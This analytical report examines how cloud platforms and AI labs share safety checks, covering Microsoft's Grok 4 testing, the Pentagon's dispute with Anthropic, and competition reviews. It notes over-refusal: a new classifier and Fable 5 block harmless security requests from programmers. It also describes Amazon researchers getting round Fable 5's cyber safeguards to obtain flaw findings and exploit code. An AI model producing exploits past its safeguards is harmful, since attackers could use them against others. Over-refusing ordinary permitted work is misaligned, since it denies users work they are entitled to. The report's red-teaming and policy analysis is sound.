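Apple's relationship with OpenAI has broken down. On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets to build its own devices. ABC News' *Apple files lawsuit accusing ChatGPT maker OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2026) called this "a major rupture" in the partnership. In October OpenAI alleged that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased product to Apple, and it asked the judge for time to investigate and perhaps file its own claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

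OpenAI also complained in a September court filing that ChatGPT had performed far worse in Siri than it had hoped, and it had earlier considered suing Apple, according to AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026). None of the reported complaints is about how safely ChatGPT answers Siri's users. Because Apple brings OpenAI so little business, it also has little influence over when OpenAI releases a model.

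ChatGPT was also due to lose its special place in Apple's software. Shortly before Apple presented iOS 27, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) reported that users would be able to choose any AI service that supported a new feature called Extensions. Siri would still run on Apple's models. iDrop News' *iOS 27 May Let You Choose Your Own ‘Siri Replacement’* predicted that Apple would attach disclaimers to the outside services.

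With Extensions, each lab would apply its own safeguards to the questions it received, and Apple's main check on all the labs would be the App Store's rules. A user whose question Claude refused could ask Gemini the same thing a moment later, and neither Anthropic nor Google would know about the request to the other. Only the user's phone would handle both requests, and Apple has promised its users that it won't look at them.

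## Do the platforms add safety checks of their own?

Apple chooses which chatbots its App Store carries, and Microsoft and Amazon choose which models their clouds sell. Both cloud companies have published safety frameworks, but neither company's framework requires it to test Claude or an OpenAI model before selling it. Microsoft and Amazon have tested other labs' models anyway, and in two cases the tests affected what customers could use.

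### Whose models the frameworks cover

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) applies to Microsoft's own most advanced models. It covers another company's model only if Microsoft retrains it using more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If Microsoft doesn't know how much computation that was, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Microsoft does no retraining when it sells Claude unchanged, so the framework doesn't cover Claude in that case.

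Microsoft writes that its framework "governs first party frontier model development", meaning models it develops itself, although one sentence could be read more broadly. In that sentence, Microsoft says it screens any model that falls under the frontier AI rules of the EU, California or New York, and OpenAI's models surely do.

Microsoft has a wider review programme for everything it develops and deploys, including products that contain a partner's model. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), staff reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026, as well as more than 450 uses that Microsoft classes as sensitive. Those figures don't measure how often staff stopped or changed a product.

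Amazon's framework is simpler and covers only "frontier models developed by Amazon", which in practice means its Nova family. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), who work at Amazon, used it to evaluate Nova 2.0 Lite, after an earlier evaluation of the larger Nova Premier. Amazon has since cut jobs in the division that builds these models and is retiring Premier while it works on a new frontier model, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life*. For now, the framework doesn't cover the strongest models on Amazon's cloud.

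Apple appears to have no comparable framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation group METR, lists twelve published frameworks, including Microsoft's and Amazon's but none from Apple. Apple is also not on the list of companies that promised to publish one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul but did not.

Platforms have a reasonable case for keeping their own checks narrow. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own safety frameworks and know their models better than a cloud company does, so a full second evaluation might mostly repeat their work. But a platform that relies on the lab's tests can't catch what the lab missed.

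### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

Microsoft first runs a quick screen, using benchmarks of general skills such as scientific reasoning and advanced programming. It does this during and after training, before release, and at least every six months. If a model's results are at frontier level, testers assess it more deeply. They try to draw out everything it can do, for example by giving it extra training or connecting it to other software, and rate it low, medium, high or critical for each danger.

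Amazon sets a single threshold for each danger. Its testers first measure the most a model can do, then check whether the safeguards stop people from using any dangerous ability.

| | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | "High" if the model meaningfully helps someone with a general science education make and deliver a known weapon | The model enables a non-expert to reliably make and use one |
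| Cyberattacks | "High" if it meaningfully helps someone of low to medium skill launch highly disruptive attacks | It enables a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them |
| Working without people | "High" if it can do several days' general work alone, or nearly all coding at expert level | It can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models |
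| Who decides on release | The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Senior leadership |
| What follows | More safeguards until the rating is medium or low; otherwise a pause in development and release | No public release until the safeguards are adequate |

Microsoft's rules would apply to an autonomous model sooner than Amazon's, because Amazon's threshold is met only when a model can fully replace human researchers. Microsoft promises to pause development if it can't control a risk, while Amazon promises only to hold back the release. In February 2026 Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks its rules cover, but it has not yet set thresholds for either.

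At both Amazon and Microsoft, executives make the final decision about a product their company wants to sell. Amazon's testers report dangerous results to the chief security officer, the lawyers, and the head of the division that built the model. Microsoft adds internal audit and board oversight. Its executives must also judge that a model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, which leaves them a lot of discretion.

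Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. If Microsoft had built a model like that, its testers would almost certainly rate the model's cyberattack risk as high or critical before any safeguards, and its executives would need a written case for releasing it. Microsoft's framework requires neither the rating nor the written case for Mythos because Anthropic built it, though Microsoft is free to run the same tests.

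### How the written policies score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company received 0% for a criterion it didn't mention and 100% for exemplary treatment, and a firm promise scored higher than a phrase like "may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Microsoft, for example, scored 7% for identifying risks, 13% for analysing them, 28% for treating them and 25% for governance, an average of about 18%.

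The latest comparable ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. The index covers benchmark results and the companies' survey answers as well as written policy. It doesn't grade Microsoft, Amazon or Apple. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gives the letter grades, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the scores out of 4.

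| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall, 2025 | Index grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% | Not graded |

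The median overall score in 2025 was 18%. Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard, so low scores were to be expected, but they also calculated that a company copying the best provision from each of its peers would reach 54%. Their scores are now somewhat out of date because Microsoft and Anthropic both rewrote their frameworks in February 2026.

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Internal auditors check whether a team followed the company's rules, and they don't report to that team. They could settle a dispute like the ones at OpenAI over whether the joint safety board had approved a model. The 2026 index also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without top executives' agreement. Its reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause.

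The two labs with the largest platform deals have the highest scores in the table, but the partnerships may not be the reason. People worried about AI safety founded both labs, which could explain the scores just as well. At the Seoul summit, all twelve companies promised to publish a framework, so the frameworks also have a common cause other than partnerships. To credit or blame a partner, an observer would need to find a provision that a lab added or dropped at the partner's request, and the scores don't show this.

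A company's actions can also differ from its written policy. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a report on its safety tests, despite promising in its framework to share such results. Microsoft's decision about whether to sell Grok 4 is better evidence of what a platform's checks can achieve.

### Microsoft's delay of Grok 4

In July 2025 Microsoft was preparing to offer Grok 4 on Azure when the Grok chatbot praised Hitler in posts on X. The Verge's *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* reports that the posts alarmed people at Microsoft, whose testers spent the month trying to make Grok 4 misbehave. One source called some of the testers' early reports "very ugly".

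By early August, Microsoft had changed its plans and was preparing a private preview of Grok 4 for a handful of customers instead of a general launch, according to Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* reports that Microsoft opened the model to all Azure customers after that trial. By then Microsoft had evaluated the model and switched on Azure's content filter by default, and it advised customers to add safeguards suited to their own business, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Launches xAI’s Grok 4 on Azure AI Foundry for Enterprise Use*.

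This is fairly good evidence of a platform acting as a second reviewer. Microsoft was preparing to launch the model, tested it, and restricted access to it. The main weakness is that the account of the tests comes from anonymous sources. It is also unclear whether xAI fixed the model or Microsoft relied on its own filters. Customers who bought Grok directly from xAI would have benefited only if xAI fixed the model.

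Microsoft had less to lose by delaying Grok than it would by delaying an OpenAI model. It owns more than a quarter of OpenAI, and it usually offers OpenAI's new models on Azure as soon as they come out. When GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol went on general sale there in November 2026, Microsoft (2026) advertised them as "enterprise-ready from day one". Microsoft may still have tested the models before launch, because its licence may let it start early. But there is no public case of Microsoft holding back an OpenAI model because it disliked the test results, as it did with Grok 4.

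Microsoft was still somewhat careful with Grok a year later. In September 2026 it began adding Grok models to Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Windows Central's *Grok is officially inside Microsoft Word and Excel* reports that standing instructions from Microsoft keep Grok's tone professional. Quickenden's *Grok Models coming to M365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the preview excluded the EU, Britain and European Free Trade Association countries. The notice he quotes gives no reason, and European law or data rules could explain the exclusion as easily as Microsoft's safety concerns.

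### Amazon's test of Claude Fable 5

Amazon's researchers had a much larger effect on Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, in which Amazon owns a large stake. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. The researchers found a way around some of these safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

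Two days after the release, Amazon took its findings to the US government, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. On 12 June the government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

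Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted the Treasury secretary. Tech Times also calls Jassy a member of Anthropic's board, which conflicts with Amazon's earlier statement that it would not take a board seat. Amazon declined to discuss the conversations but told Axios that governments often ask for its views on security risks because it is a large cloud provider.

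Anthropic objected strongly, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that a narrow way around its safeguards did not justify recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It later tested Amazon's method on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that eight of them, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

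Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down, but an outside expert agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that software defenders normally ask. But a source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would not have intervened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

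Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* says Amazon's testers worked with Anthropic to improve the protections before the model returned to Bedrock.

Amazon's report therefore led Anthropic to change its safeguards. Anthropic built the classifier to block the method described in the report, and probably would not have built the same one that month otherwise. Amazon spoke up despite its investment in Anthropic, which is evidence against the idea that a platform with billions of dollars in a lab will always protect the lab's sales. Amazon's motives are harder to judge, because it also sells cloud services to governments and develops competing models.

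It is much less certain that the change made anyone safer. If Anthropic's comparison is right, attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers, some of whom are trying to fix their own software. Amazon's influence came through the government, although Amazon owns Bedrock and could have stopped selling the model there. It is not reported to have done so before making its calls.

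Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since started work on a common way to judge such bypasses, known as jailbreaks. The draft asks four questions:

- How much more can someone do with the jailbreak than with tools that are already available?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could someone else find it?

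Judging by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score low on the first question because weaker models could do the same things. But a lab will usually want a low score and a competitor may want a high one, so the scale would be most useful if someone with no stake in the model applied it.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic also gives some partners its most powerful models before other customers get them. In Project Glasswing, which began in 2026, selected organisations use its Mythos models to find flaws in important software so that developers can fix them before attackers exploit them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all take part. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it gave the model only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work, while everyone else got the more restricted Fable 5.

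The platforms are sensible partners for this because so much of the world's software runs on their machines. When Amazon repairs a flaw in its own cloud, that flaw no longer threatens any of the businesses using that cloud. AWS writes that it and other members have also helped Anthropic refine the safeguards for models as capable as Mythos, mainly to keep attackers from using the models for deep research into software flaws.

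It is hard to judge what the platforms have achieved with this access. AWS writes that it saw first-hand through the project how capable the Mythos models are at security work, but it doesn't say how many flaws it found or fixed. Both numbers matter, because finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it.

Moussouris's complaint about Fable applies here too. She argues that defenders can't keep up with attackers unless every AI model helps them find flaws. Under Anthropic's arrangement, a large cloud company can get Mythos, but Fable may refuse an ordinary request from a small firm's security team about the firm's own code. AWS says it wants to get such models to more defenders, though it would also earn money by selling them.

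Through Glasswing, partners help with defence but gain no power over Anthropic's releases. Anthropic chooses the partners and decides when to offer a model more widely, except where the government intervenes, as it did in June.

### Microsoft's call for mandatory testing

In December 2026 Microsoft proposed that governments do much of the checking that its own framework doesn't require for partners' models. It wants compulsory government tests before the most advanced models are released, and legal limits on AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. These limits would become stricter as the systems become more capable and independent. Under the proposal, governments could restrict a developer's access to computing power or take stronger public control if a danger became serious enough.

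Microsoft also wants stricter customer identity checks, similar to those banks carry out. A company selling very large amounts of computing power, or access to especially dangerous capabilities, would have to identify the customer and whoever ultimately controls it, then watch for signs that the account had been stolen or was being misused. Cloud companies already do some of this for the models they host, but each applies its own rules.

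Some of these rules would benefit Microsoft commercially. It proposes that every AI agent have its own identity and limited permissions, and it already sells Entra Agent ID, which provides such identities. Large cloud companies could also afford identity checks more easily than small competitors could. Compulsory tests would apply mainly to the labs with the strongest models, including Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with Microsoft's and OpenAI's.

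Microsoft is also trying to sell more of its own models, called MAI. In November it offered businesses licences to adapt the models' weights, on condition that they run the models only in Azure, according to *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (Dobler, 2026). The condition keeps the weights on machines that Microsoft can protect and monitor. It also ties customers to Microsoft's cloud, so a safety rule that favoured this arrangement over models anyone can download would bring Microsoft more business.

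But other parts of the plan could cost Microsoft a lot. Government tests could delay OpenAI's models, which would hurt Microsoft as a shareholder and seller. Limits on computing power could reduce orders for Azure. A company interested only in sales would have little reason to ask for either, so commercial advantage doesn't fully explain the proposals. They should be judged mostly on whether they would work, with extra care over the details that happen to fit Microsoft's products.

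The paper is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's own framework. Microsoft argues that developers can't be solely responsible for the safety of frontier AI, because cloud companies and other sellers see different risks and control different safeguards. Yet its framework leaves OpenAI and Anthropic to test their own models for dangerous capabilities. Without a new law, Microsoft could require the same deeper assessment for every frontier model it sells, and publish the cases in which the results delayed a launch.

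## Do partners back a lab that refuses a government customer?

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of Claude. When Anthropic refused, the department tried to cut it off from every company that does business with the military, including Anthropic's partners Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

### The two limits that Anthropic kept

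US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the defence department has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes terms that were already looser than those for ordinary customers. The department could, for example, use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means weapons that choose and kill targets without a person deciding.

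In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal supply-chain risk designation on 3 March. *Anthropic Supply Chain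 Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it the first applied to an American company.

### Should a supplier decide what the military may do?

The government argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company's terms would give it an "operational veto". By his account, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

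Thayer (2026) makes the argument more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He worries about the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful uses of technology the military depends on.

That is a serious concern. A commander can't easily plan around a company's reading of a phrase like "mass surveillance", and nobody elected Anthropic. But this is a reason for the department to switch models, which Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it do, and not a reason for Microsoft to stop selling Claude to customers such as hospitals.

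Anthropic's two limits also deserve different amounts of deference. Anthropic knows Claude's weaknesses better than a customer does, so its judgment that Claude can't safely control weapons should carry weight. Its view that surveillance law is out of date is a political judgment, on which it has no special authority.

### Two courts, two answers

The department had relied on two different laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

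| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocks the government's measures | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
| Decision | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the department, 2–1 |
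| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for public criticism, and openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage | The department reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing military work |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the San Francisco case, found that the government had changed its argument. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it can't reach, change or shut down a model once the department has it, the government argued instead that a future version might be "poisoned". It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of the company as its only argument. Lin also noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had told Amodei in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

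The judges in Washington were more willing to accept that distrust. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, two of them worried that Claude was an unpredictable black box, while the third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Unpredictability is a reason for caution about any lab's model, and Anthropic gave much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

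The Washington ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request, noting that it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

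### Why the dispute reached the platforms

Read literally, Hegseth's announcement of 27 February would have made Microsoft, Amazon and Google choose between the military and Anthropic. A company that chose the military could not have sold Claude to anyone or rented chips to Anthropic. If all three had chosen the military, Anthropic would have lost much of its computing power and all its sales through their clouds. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported this part of the announcement.

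The formal designation was narrower, but it still affected the platforms as defence contractors. The Washington court upheld it because of the risk created when "the Department or its contractors" build Claude into the department's systems (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Microsoft (2026) told the San Francisco court in a brief that it had built Anthropic's technology into products it supplies to the department. It would have to find every such use, then remove Claude or redesign the product. Hegseth had given the department up to six months for its own transition, but the designation gave contractors no such period.

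Contractors also didn't know how far the ban went. Microsoft, for example, asked whether it could still use Claude for tasks incidental to a defence contract. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei told customers that the ban covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of a contract with the department. More than 100 business customers still contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence.

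### What Microsoft, Amazon and Google did

Microsoft gave Anthropic the most public support. It filed its brief on 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued, and asked the court to suspend the designation for existing contracts. GeekWire saw the brief as a sign of closer ties between the companies and of Microsoft's willingness to take on the government. Microsoft took a risk by opposing a major customer in court under its own name.

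The brief gave weaker support to Anthropic's limits. Microsoft wrote that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or to "start a war without human control". Using a drone that picks and kills its own targets in a war already under way would break Anthropic's rule on weapons, but it would not clearly break Microsoft's. Most of the brief was about costs to contractors. Microsoft did not argue that the department should accept Anthropic's terms, and it cited OpenAI's new agreement as a sign that a compromise was possible.

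Amazon and Google were quieter. Amazon, Google and Microsoft filed no briefs in their own names in Washington while the court was deciding whether to suspend the designation, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Four technology trade associations filed there in support of Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity. Two of the lawyers on Microsoft's San Francisco brief also appear on a later brief from the Industry Trade Associations (2026). Large companies often prefer to oppose a government through a trade body, but that doesn't establish what Amazon or Google wanted these groups to argue.

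Microsoft, Google and Amazon all kept selling Claude to other customers. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the designation allowed Claude to stay in its office software, GitHub and Foundry for everyone except the Pentagon, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. Google and Amazon interpreted the designation the same way. Amazon also said it was helping customers move defence work from Claude to alternatives on its own cloud, so it could keep the military as a customer without selling it Claude.

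Less is known about what the companies told Anthropic in private. Reuters reported in early March that Amodei had discussed the dispute with Amazon's Andy Jassy, and that some of Anthropic's investors wanted to calm it down. No published filing shows a platform asking Anthropic to drop either limit. Amazon and Google agreed to larger deals with Anthropic that April, while the Washington designation was still in force, so neither seems to have punished Anthropic for refusing.

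### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. The terms OpenAI published let the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, the wording Anthropic had refused. OpenAI says the agreement still rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions about people.

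OpenAI's clause on weapons is narrower than Anthropic's. It applies only where the law or the department's policy requires human control, and that policy does not ban autonomous weapons outright. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes to those rules should not loosen the contract's limits. After public criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

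OpenAI obtained more technical control than Anthropic had. It runs the models in the cloud instead of installing them on equipment in the field, keeps its own safety filters and has security-cleared staff involved, which gives it some means of catching violations. Claude Gov gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see it, and no monitoring system could step in. Anthropic therefore had almost no way to enforce its rules, which were stricter than OpenAI's. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was writing about a competitor on the day it announced its deal.

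### Whose rules bind the customer?

A lab's usage policy is a contract term, so it binds only those who agree to it. When the department used Claude through a partner's platform, the partner had agreed to Anthropic's policy for military work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California calls that policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see how the department used the model. If the department had broken a limit, the partner would probably have been the first to know and would have had to confront its own customer.

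A lab's policy may not apply to customers who get its models through a partner. OpenAI's public policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. But Microsoft had begun offering OpenAI's models to US government customers through Azure in 2023, and Wired reported in March 2026 that the Defense Department had experimented with them while the ban was in force. Both companies said Azure customers were subject to Microsoft's terms, not OpenAI's policy.

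The Intercept reported that Microsoft, in an October 2023 presentation to the Defense Department, suggested using OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, to help train battlefield software. Microsoft said it had not begun doing so, and OpenAI said it had not been involved in the presentation.

This is a clear case of a partnership weakening a lab's restriction, even if nobody broke a contract. Anyone who read OpenAI's policy in 2023 would have thought the military could not use its models. In practice, the ban covered only OpenAI's direct customers, and the military could get the models through Microsoft. OpenAI could have prevented this by requiring Microsoft to apply the same ban, if Microsoft had agreed.

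### Did the partners protect the limits or their sales?

In the Anthropic dispute, the three platforms mainly protected their right to sell Claude. Microsoft's brief also supported Anthropic's limits, but in it Microsoft asked for time to adjust its contracts, and a suspension would have helped Microsoft whether or not the limits survived. None of the three is known to have refused to sell the department other models until it accepted limits like Anthropic's.

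The partners' commercial interest in Anthropic still helped it keep refusing. If they had fully obeyed Hegseth's first announcement, Anthropic might have had to give in within weeks. Instead, they kept supplying it with computing power and customers, so it could afford to lose the department's business and fight in court. A lab with weaker partners, or with one partner that depended heavily on military contracts, would have found it harder to refuse.

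The same partners also made Anthropic easier to replace. A cloud provider that offers several labs' models can move a customer from one to another, as Amazon offered to do, and the replacement may come with looser rules. Anthropic kept its limits, but they no longer apply to the department once it stops using Claude. To preserve them, a platform could write the same limits into its own terms for every model it sells to the military. Microsoft, which has told a court that it opposes domestic mass surveillance by AI, could start by prohibiting that use.

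## What do regulators require of each partner?

Regulators have mostly let the platforms write their own safety terms. Competition authorities in the United States and Britain obtained the confidential contracts, but to investigate market power, not safety. Safety laws covering dangerous models place nearly all their duties on the company that trained the model and very few on a company that sells it.

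### The US study of the contracts

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. FTC staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They used material supplied up to September 2024, which predates most of the current deals, and redacted many names and figures to protect trade secrets, but the study is still strong evidence because the companies were legally required to answer.

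At least one partnership let the platform's executives consult with the lab and advise it, and at least one gave the platform advance notice of important decisions. Some platforms used these rights more than others. The investor Reid Hoffman also sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's board in 2023.

Exclusivity terms could affect safety most directly. At least one lab had to release new models on its partner's cloud at the same time as it released them itself. A platform that wanted another week of tests could therefore delay the lab's own launch, and a lab with a fixed launch date could press the platform to cut its tests short. Staff did not name the companies or describe a launch that the term affected.

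According to public reports at the time, Anthropic had promised to spend $4 billion or more with Amazon and $3 billion or more with Google. One platform noted privately that it was risking little, because it could resell the machines or use them itself if its lab ran out of money. A platform in that position has less need for its lab to keep growing. However, the 2026 commitments are more than twenty times larger, and the machines behind them would be harder to resell.

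The platforms also received a great deal of confidential information, including model specifications, development methods and how models were tested and deployed. One saw weekly revenue trends, and another planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. In at least one partnership, engineers could spend most of their time working inside the other company. Such an engineer might notice a skipped test long before an outside evaluator did. The FTC was concerned that the platforms would use what they learned to build competing products.

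The agency asked the companies about their contracts, each partner's influence over business decisions, effects on competition, exclusivity, and what they had told other governments, but none of its questions mentioned safety. One question covered decisions to launch or discontinue products, so the answers could have included evidence of a partner delaying a dangerous model, but only by chance. The study reached no conclusion about whether anyone had broken the law. Ferguson (2025) dissented from part of the study in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, and became the agency's chairman a few days later.

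The FTC has since begun to ask about safety, and it has mainly asked the labs. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported an investigation that also covers the evaluation group METR. *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) linked the investigation to growing concern that AI could seriously harm people. In October the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records of safety incidents, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

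### Why Britain took no action

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships one at a time. It can review a deal only if the deal creates a "relevant merger situation", which has three conditions:

1. The two companies have come under common ownership or control.
2. The target's UK turnover exceeds a threshold, then £70 million, or the two companies together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK.
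3. No more than four months have passed since the deal took place or its main facts became public.

British law has three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect a company's commercial policy. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy, and the highest is outright legal control. Moving to a higher level also counts as a merger.

| Partnership | Decision | Level of control | Turnover and share of supply |
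|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Anthropic | 27 September 2024: no merger | Not decided | Neither test met |
| Google–Anthropic | 19 November 2024: no merger | No material influence | Turnover test not met; share of supply not decided |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | 5 March 2025: no merger | High degree of material influence, but not control | Not decided |

In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and Microsoft agreed. But the CMA had not investigated in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in Britain, and by 2023 it was too late to challenge that influence. It could intervene only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. Until 2023, Microsoft also had the right to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit, but it never did.

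Officials read internal documents about the week in which OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver". They thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but they also gave weight to the staff petition. Altman passed on Microsoft's views about the new board, but those views were not decisive. This is the best independent account of Microsoft's part in the crisis, and it supports the view that Microsoft's offer of jobs mattered but did not decide the outcome alone.

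The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) records that the formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and closed the next day, after fifteen months of preliminary work. Critics suspected that government pressure on regulators to promote economic growth had influenced the result, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The decision instead says that Microsoft gave up some of its control over OpenAI's computing in January 2025, which made it harder to support a finding that Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

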